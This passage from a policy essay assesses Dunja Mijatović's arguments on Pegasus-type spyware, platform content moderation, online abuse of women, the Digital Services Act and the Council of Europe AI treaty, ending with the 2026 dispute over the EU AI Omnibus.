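For the surveillance to be lawful, a law has to specify which offences, activities and people the state may monitor, limit how long it may do so, and set out what happens to the data. Independent bodies have to supervise it, and targets need a way to complain. Mijatović argued that Pegasus could not meet these conditions even under a well-written law, and she called its lawful use "virtually unimaginable". It exposes everyone around the target, and she thought that nobody could restrict it to one person or period. Infections are also so hard to detect that victims may never learn they have grounds to complain.

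The use of spyware must also have a legitimate aim. Mijatović relied on what governments had done with it. There was little evidence that it had prevented crimes and much evidence that governments had used it to spy on journalists, activists and opposition politicians, usually in the name of national security. This is a strong argument against those governments, but it does not show that a government could never have a legitimate aim in using spyware.

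Finally, the surveillance must be necessary and proportionate. She wrote that the court allows secret surveillance only against an aggravated threat, after ordinary methods have failed. Given how much Pegasus collects, she found it "difficult to imagine" a case that would justify using it. This is more cautious than her conclusion on lawfulness, perhaps because it is easier to imagine a grave enough threat than a way to limit the spyware.

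Mijatović asked states to impose a strict moratorium on the export, sale, transfer and use of zero-click spyware such as Pegasus. She also asked them to adopt a legal framework for modern surveillance, with judicial and parliamentary oversight and redress for victims. It made sense to include exports because European companies were part of the trade. She mentioned reports that Predator, a European product, had reached a Sudanese militia.

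### Could spyware ever be lawful?

A moratorium is an odd remedy for something that could hardly ever be lawful. If no law can make Pegasus acceptable, states should ban it rather than pause while they write better laws. Mijatović's position would be consistent if her framework applied only to other surveillance tools, but she did not say that it did, or say when the moratorium should end.

Others have since chosen between a ban and regulation. *Spyware and state abuse* (2025), by EDRi, a European network of digital rights groups, concludes that only a full ban respects human rights. The *Report on a rule of law and human rights compliant regulation* (2024), by the Venice Commission, the Council of Europe's advisory body on constitutional law, takes regulation as its subject, which assumes that a state could use spyware lawfully.

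The Venice Commission shared Mijatović's main worry about spyware. Tošić (2026), in *The Negation of Human Rights Under the Pretext of "Security"*, a paper on Serbia, quotes the Commission's warning that spyware collects irrelevant data about people around the target, which "raises serious questions about the proportionality of any use". Mijatović treated this worry as close to decisive, while the Commission still thought it worth asking what rules could control spyware.

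Its report also contains some of the better evidence for allowing spyware on security grounds. A Dutch study found that police had used spyware in 26 criminal investigations between March 2019 and March 2021, into crimes including murder and terrorism. This suggests that a state can use spyware sparingly and publish figures about it without giving away its operations, though it does not show that the police needed spyware in all 26 investigations or that their tools were as intrusive as Pegasus. Austria's Constitutional Court, however, struck down a spyware law in 2019, partly because the law did not guarantee effective, independent oversight.

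PACE took a middle position in 2023. A report to PACE proposed limiting Pegasus-type spyware to exceptional cases, as a last resort against serious crimes or genuine threats to national security. It also proposed that no state use such spyware until the Venice Commission had found its surveillance law fully in line with the European Convention. Mijatović's moratorium has no such end point. In October, PACE voted 91 to 16 to adopt a resolution based on the report, according to Agence Europe's *Parliamentary Assembly of Council of Europe calls for investigations*. The resolution urged Poland, Hungary, Greece, Spain and Azerbaijan to investigate possible abuses.

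The Hungarian Civil Liberties Union's *Written comment* (2025), submitted to the Strasbourg court with three other groups, proposes ways to supervise spyware in practice. It recommends that judges know exactly what a tool can do before they approve it, and that the software's operators log every piece of data they retrieve and narrow the search as the investigation goes on. If these measures are feasible, Mijatović was wrong to think that no law could make supervision work.

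The groups' experience supports her position more than their proposals do. Between 2010 and 2021, Hungarian judges approved every national security surveillance request that needed their permission, and the bodies that authorise surveillance did not learn which technology the services would use. A Hungarian who suspects they are under surveillance has to ask the intelligence services, which automatically refuse to answer. A lawsuit then takes about two years. A claimant who wins receives only the file number of a classified document, which the authorities will not let them read.

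In Greece, the journalist Thanasis Koukakis asked the communications privacy authority whether the intelligence service had monitored him. Parliament then retroactively abolished notification in national security cases. A later amendment restored notification, but people must wait three years to ask and are then told only how long the surveillance lasted.

Mijatović's claim is therefore more convincing as a judgment about institutions than about technology. A country might be able to use spyware lawfully if its judges were well informed and its regulator could inspect the logs. There is little sign that the governments most eager to buy Pegasus met either condition.

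### Spyware since 2023

States did not adopt the moratorium, and the attacks continued. About two weeks after the Comment appeared, someone infected Galina Timchenko's iPhone with spyware while she was in Berlin for a meeting of Russian independent media. Timchenko runs the exiled Russian news site Meduza. Access Now's *Joint Written Submissions* (2026) describes her case and those of seven other journalists and activists in the EU, most of them exiles from Russia or Belarus. Investigators thought one government operator was probably behind at least three of the attacks, but could not identify the government. The victims sought help only because Apple had warned them, in some cases years after the attack.

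Serbia shows a gap in the moratorium. Tošić cites a December 2024 Amnesty International investigation, which found that the authorities had secretly infected the phones of activists and journalists while detaining or questioning them. In several cases they used NoviSpy, which was developed in Serbia. Mijatović had warned that the industry would keep developing new tools, but in this case physical access to the phones was enough. A moratorium on zero-click tools would not have covered NoviSpy, because nobody had to import it or break into the phones remotely.

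The EU's Media Freedom Act of 2024 restricts the use of spyware against journalists and normally requires a judge to approve it first. Access Now objects that the Act has broad exceptions for national security and the public interest, and allows surveillance without prior approval in urgent cases. Hungary and Italy had done nothing to implement the Act, and the European Commission had not taken any steps to enforce it.

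The Strasbourg court may settle some of this. In April 2026 it had 32 pending applications about Pegasus in Azerbaijan, as well as a group of Polish cases. The lead Polish case is that of Krzysztof Brejza, an opposition politician. Pegasus extracted ten years of communications from his phone. But the Hungarian Civil Liberties Union says Poland itself has found that the surveillance broke Polish law. The judges could therefore rule for Brejza without deciding whether a better law would have made the surveillance acceptable, much as they avoided the general question about facial recognition in Glukhin's case.

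## Online platforms, private companies and the AI treaty

Mijatović thought online platforms took down too much lawful speech, often with software that outsiders could not check. She also thought they left up too much abuse and helped disinformation spread. It is hard to reduce one of these problems without making the other worse, and she never fully explained how states should do it.

### Upload filters and troll armies

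In her July 2018 Comment for the Council of Europe, Mijatović's main example of content moderation was the use of filters by Facebook and YouTube to detect violent extremist videos. She welcomed the aim but feared that such filters could also restrict legitimate speech, and there was no information about how the companies decided which videos were "clearly illegal content". A filter might remove a journalist's footage of an attack along with a recruitment video, for example, and no outsider would know how often this happened.

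She had similar concerns about the EU's proposed copyright directive, which critics expected to make platforms check posts as people upload them. Upload filters are harder to monitor than later removals, because readers never see the blocked posts and so cannot notice that they are missing. Filters also have to account for context, since a parody may use the same footage as a pirated copy. The EU adopted the directive in 2019, and its Court of Justice upheld the upload rule in 2022 on the understanding that filters must adequately distinguish lawful uploads from unlawful ones.

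Only one sentence of the Comment dealt with bots, "troll armies" and the algorithms that decide what users see. Mijatović said more about manipulation in November 2019, at an OSCE event in Vienna opened by the organisation's Secretary General (Greminger, 2019). In her speech, *Governing the digital world to protect democracy and security* (Council of Europe), she said people had spread disinformation and incitement to violence by "tricking the algorithms" of social media platforms with bots and fake accounts. She thought this had helped anti-democratic movements and far-right parties, particularly around elections and referendums.

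Ranking software tends to promote posts that get a lot of reactions, so a few hundred fake accounts can make a post look popular and get it shown to real people. Mijatović said there was "no lack of evidence" of such manipulation but did not cite any. It is harder to establish whether the manipulation changes how people vote.

### The June 2021 speech to media ministers

In June 2021, Mijatović (2021) gave her most detailed speech on platforms to an online conference of European media ministers. She said social media companies could shape public debate "with little accountability, if any". Several states were writing laws on platforms, and she wanted them to include clear, predictable rules for all content moderation and effective remedies against "all decisions related to user content". On a natural reading, this includes decisions to leave a post up, so someone threatened by a post should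 have a remedy too.

Her other main subject was the safety of journalists. Threats and smear campaigns against journalists were widespread on social media and could lead them to censor themselves. She largely blamed politicians, who posted some of the worst material when they should have condemned it. She also criticised abusive lawsuits intended to stop critical reporting.

Mijatović then noted that some states had introduced prison sentences during the pandemic for spreading "false information". This complicates her own complaint about disinformation, because a government that can decide what counts as false can use that power against the press. She did not say how a law on platforms should avoid this. She acknowledged that several questions still needed better answers, including what to do when a company based outside Europe harms people in Europe.

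### Abuse of women online

She argued most strongly for removing content when she wrote about violence against women. In her November 2020 statement *Stop cyberviolence against women and girls*, she called for criminal law to cover online abuse and for women to have an easy way to report it and get it removed. She presented this as protecting speech: "If states do not act, then online freedom of expression is threatened." If threats drive women off a platform, a company that removes nothing is not protecting their freedom to speak.

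In the Council of Europe's *No space for violence against women and girls in the digital world*, a 2022 Comment, Mijatović described misogynist attacks on her when she was a broadcasting regulator in Sarajevo and later at the OSCE. Most of the attackers were anonymous, and some spread false stories about her family. She also cited figures on who suffers most, such as the black British MP who received 45% of all the abuse recorded against women MPs active on Twitter between January and early June 2017.

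The Comment includes a case from Serbia that shows the difficulty, although Mijatović did not use it that way. After revelations of sexual violence at an educational institution, women set up a Facebook page where others could describe their experiences anonymously. They received threats and sexist jokes, and some users reported the page to Facebook without good reason. If Facebook had removed pages as soon as enough people complained, it would have silenced the women Mijatović wanted it to protect.

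Software does not remove the problem. Suppose a platform gets 10 million posts a day, and one in a thousand is an illegal threat. A filter that catches 95% of the threats and wrongly flags 1% of the lawful posts will remove 9,500 threats and 99,900 lawful posts a day. The company can adjust the filter to remove fewer lawful posts, but it will then miss more threats.

Mijatović tied removal to the law, asking states to enforce companies' obligations to restrict "illegal content" in line with free expression standards and "as interpreted by the judiciary". This approach works fairly well for death threats or intimate images shared without consent. In Belgium, the equality body was filing a criminal complaint against a platform that had refused to take such images down. It works less well for repeated sneering comments about a woman in public life, which may be lawful. A platform can still remove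 such comments under its own rules, but Mijatović had found platforms' rules too opaque in 2018.

### What the Digital Services Act changed

The EU's Digital Services Act, which has applied in full since February 2024, meets much of what she asked for in June 2021:

- A platform that removes or restricts a post must normally give the user its reasons, and state whether it used software to make the decision.
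- Its terms of service must describe how it moderates content, including with algorithms.
- All but the smallest platforms must offer a free appeal, and may not leave the outcome to software alone. People who reported a post can also appeal if the platform leaves it up.
- Users can then go to an independent dispute body, although its decision does not bind the platform.

The Act covers any company that offers its services in the EU, wherever it is based, which answers one of the questions she had left open. The largest platforms must also assess and reduce the risks they create for elections, free expression and women facing abuse, so they must at least consider both of her concerns together.

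Appeals are a limited remedy for news and politics, though, because a post restored a week later may have lost most of its readers. National law still largely determines which speech is illegal, so the Act does not fix a bad national law on false information. The Act can also do little about a minister who insults journalists, and people in the United Kingdom, Turkey or Serbia cannot rely on it.

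### Why she did not trust self-regulation

In her January 2021 speech for the Council of Europe, Mijatović accepted that a number of businesses were applying voluntary standards in good faith. "But they are not enough", she said, because standards vary around the world and self-regulation is unlikely to prevent bad business practice from harming people's rights. She argued that states, which have to protect those rights, have a duty to ensure that companies that design, develop or use AI do not violate them. She had said almost the same in Vienna 14 months earlier.

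The argument holds even if most companies behave well, since a voluntary code does not constrain a company that ignores it. O'Flaherty (2025), in *AI*, a speech at the British Parliament, made a similar point by imagining Henry Ford telling the same parliament in 1900 that it needed no rules of the road because each car would regulate itself. The comparison suits dangerous products better than speech, because rules about what people may post can give a government much more power over its critics than traffic laws do.

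Her practical proposals were still as mild as in Helsinki. She had earlier wanted states to "push" companies to assess their systems, but by January 2021 she talked about "encouraging" them, which leaves compliance voluntary. She ended the January speech by thanking the committee preparing a legal framework on AI, which could make the duty to assess systems binding.

### Her demands on the AI treaty

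That work led to the AI treaty, a framework convention that covers the effects of AI on human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The Council of Europe's member states negotiated it with the EU and 11 other states, including the United States, Canada and Japan. On 13 March 2024, less than three weeks before she left office, Mijatović set out her demands for it in a statement on the Council of Europe website. The Committee of Ministers adopted the treaty two months later. The table compares her demands with the text that the Council of Europe (2024) opened for signature that September.

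| What Mijatović asked for | What the treaty provides | Met? |
|---|---|---|
| A legal framework against violations by public bodies and companies alike | Article 3: states apply the treaty to public authorities and companies acting for them. For other companies, they apply the same rules or take "other appropriate measures" | Partly |
| Exemptions only where lawful, necessary and proportionate | Article 3: states need not apply the treaty to AI that protects national security. It excludes national defence, and most research on systems not yet in use | Mostly not |
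| Clear criteria, across all the states, for banning unacceptable uses | Article 16: each state assesses the need for a ban or moratorium on uses it considers incompatible with human rights, democracy or the rule of law | No |
| An effective remedy, including human review of automated decisions | Articles 14 and 15: accessible and effective remedies, information to contest decisions, a way to complain and procedural safeguards, but no express right to human review | Mostly |

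The treaty's rule on companies falls furthest short of Mijatović's standards. According to the explanatory report (Council of Europe, 2024), the "other appropriate measures" need not include new legislation and can be voluntary. A government can therefore meet its obligation with the kind of self-regulation that she had been calling inadequate since 2019.

Like Mijatović, the Council's parliamentary assembly (PACE) wanted more from the treaty. It had always held that the treaty should cover private actors. *Council of Europe Finalizes Draft AI Treaty*, by the American campaign group CAIDP, quotes the assembly's regret that the draft "does not cover to an equal extent public and private actors".

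The exemption for national security is limited. According to the explanatory report, security services must still obey other human rights treaties, and the AI treaty still covers ordinary police work unless national security is at stake. An intelligence agency that used facial recognition to follow a protester would still have to justify this under the European Convention. But the state would not have to apply the AI treaty's rules on documentation and complaints, which might have helped the protester find out about the surveillance.

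The treaty adds very little on bans. A state can already ban a use of AI that it considers incompatible with human rights, and Article 16 does not require it to act if it sees no problem. Mijatović wanted common criteria because governments disagree about which uses are unacceptable.

Mijatović was most successful on remedies. The treaty requires that people receive enough information to contest a decision that an AI system made or "substantially informed". This makes it easier to prove that a risk score is wrong when the authority holds all the information. But each state decides what "substantially informed" means and which systems affect human rights significantly enough for the rule to apply. Human review appears only in the explanatory report, as an example of a good safeguard, and that report is not an authoritative interpretation of the treaty.

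Article 26 of the treaty also requires each state to have an independent oversight body with adequate powers and resources. If that body is new, the state must promote cooperation between it and existing human rights structures, where practicable. Mijatović had wanted independent oversight since 2018, though she did not mention it in the March statement.

### Why the wording is loose

The explanatory report gives the drafters' shared reasons, though not the positions of individual governments. The Committee of Ministers had asked for a framework convention that set out general principles and was "conducive to innovation". Because the negotiating states had very different legal systems and AI has a huge range of uses, the drafters thought each government was best placed to choose its own measures. They expected states that exempt companies from the full rules to change their approach as their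 regulation of the private sector develops. They excluded defence because the Council of Europe's founding statute leaves it outside the organisation's work.

Stoyanova, in *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, also attributes the treaty's treatment of public authorities and companies to the setting in which states negotiated it. The drafters intended only to help states apply existing human rights to AI, not to create new ones. This makes sense for the Council's own members, which the European Convention already binds.

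These reasons are stronger for some provisions than for others. Countries with different courts and regulators need some freedom in how they supervise a benefits agency or a bank. Different legal traditions seem a weaker reason for not agreeing on even a short list of unacceptable uses of AI, since the EU's 27 members agreed on one in the AI Act. A treaty with such a list might have lost some of the non-European states, but Mijatović could fairly have replied that their signatures mean less if the treaty commits them to so little.

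### Signatures, ratifications and legal force

The treaty was not in force in late October 2026. According to *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights* in the Dutch government's Treaty Database, it had 21 signatories on 23 October, but only the EU had ratified it. The treaty needs five ratifications, at least three of them from Council of Europe member states, and the EU is not a member state. A waiting period of just over three months follows the fifth qualifying ratification, so even if four countries ratified in December 2026, the treaty could not take effect before April 2027.

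The EU signed the treaty as a bloc. Of the 19 Council of Europe states outside the EU, all except Azerbaijan, Monaco, Serbia and Turkey had signed.

Three signatories declared how they would deal with private companies. Norway will apply the treaty's principles and obligations to them in full, the EU will do so through the AI Act, and Ukraine chose "other appropriate measures". The remaining signatories do not have to decide until they ratify.

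The European Parliament supported the treaty by 455 votes to 101, with 74 abstentions, according to European Interest's *Parliament approves EU signature of Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The Council of Europe (2026) announced the EU's ratification on 15 May 2026, at a meeting of ministers in Moldova. The Council of Europe's *Framework Convention Marks Two Years* (2026) called the ratification a significant milestone and reported that a conference in Zurich would discuss Switzerland's path to ratification. O'Flaherty had said in his speech at the British Parliament that the treaty "comes to nothing until it is ratified". The United Kingdom signed the treaty on the first day it was open for signature but had still not ratified it ten months after his speech.

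### The 2026 dispute over deregulation

In his London speech of December 2025, O'Flaherty also rejected the idea that regulation stifles innovation, citing China's AI industry as both heavily regulated and very creative. This example shows that the two can coexist, but not that regulation has no drawbacks, and much of China's regulation serves censorship. He was more convincing when he cited research by Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University, who attributes Europe's lag to fragmented capital markets, harsh bankruptcy laws and restrictive immigration policies, among other causes.

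The immediate dispute is over the EU's "AI Omnibus", a law proposed in November 2025 to simplify the AI Act. It could delay the Act's rules on high-risk systems, which were due to apply from August 2026. A related package, the Digital Omnibus, would change the EU's other digital laws. The Jacques Delors Centre's *The EU's Digital and AI Omnibus* finds that the Digital Omnibus would change the substance of the law without a proper assessment of the effects, although supporters presented it as technical changes to reduce companies' costs.

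On 17 March 2026, O'Flaherty published his notes from a consultation with civil society groups. In the Council of Europe announcement, he warned that simplification "must not mean the removal of safeguards", and that careless changes could suggest that human rights come second to deregulation. He did not object to simpler rules as such. He also called the debate unbalanced, because millions were being spent on lobbying for deregulation while organisations that defend the public interest were losing their funding.

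Participants in the consultation also shared Mijatović's worry about disinformation, warning that AI was now flooding people with false material, with particular harm to children, migrants, women and LGBTI people. The troll armies in her 2018 Comment needed people to write their posts, but a language model can write them at very little cost. In the Council of Europe's *March news roundup* (2026), O'Flaherty asked lawmakers to ensure that new measures against disinformation strengthen the AI Act and the Digital Services Act.

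EU negotiators reached a provisional deal on the AI Omnibus on 7 May. In *AI Omnibus* (2026), the ECNL, a group that works on the law affecting civil society, welcomed the rejection of some of the most dangerous changes but concluded that the deal still weakens protection of fundamental rights. Naranjo and Day were harsher in *Digital Omnibus Moves Forward, Trampling Fundamental Rights*, describing lawmakers as ready to weaken safeguards to benefit large technology companies.

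Eight days after agreeing to loosen the AI Act, the EU ratified the AI treaty and promised to apply its principles to companies through that Act. Once in force, the treaty could in theory limit further loosening, but its obligations are so flexible that the EU could probably cut much more from the Act without clearly breaching them.
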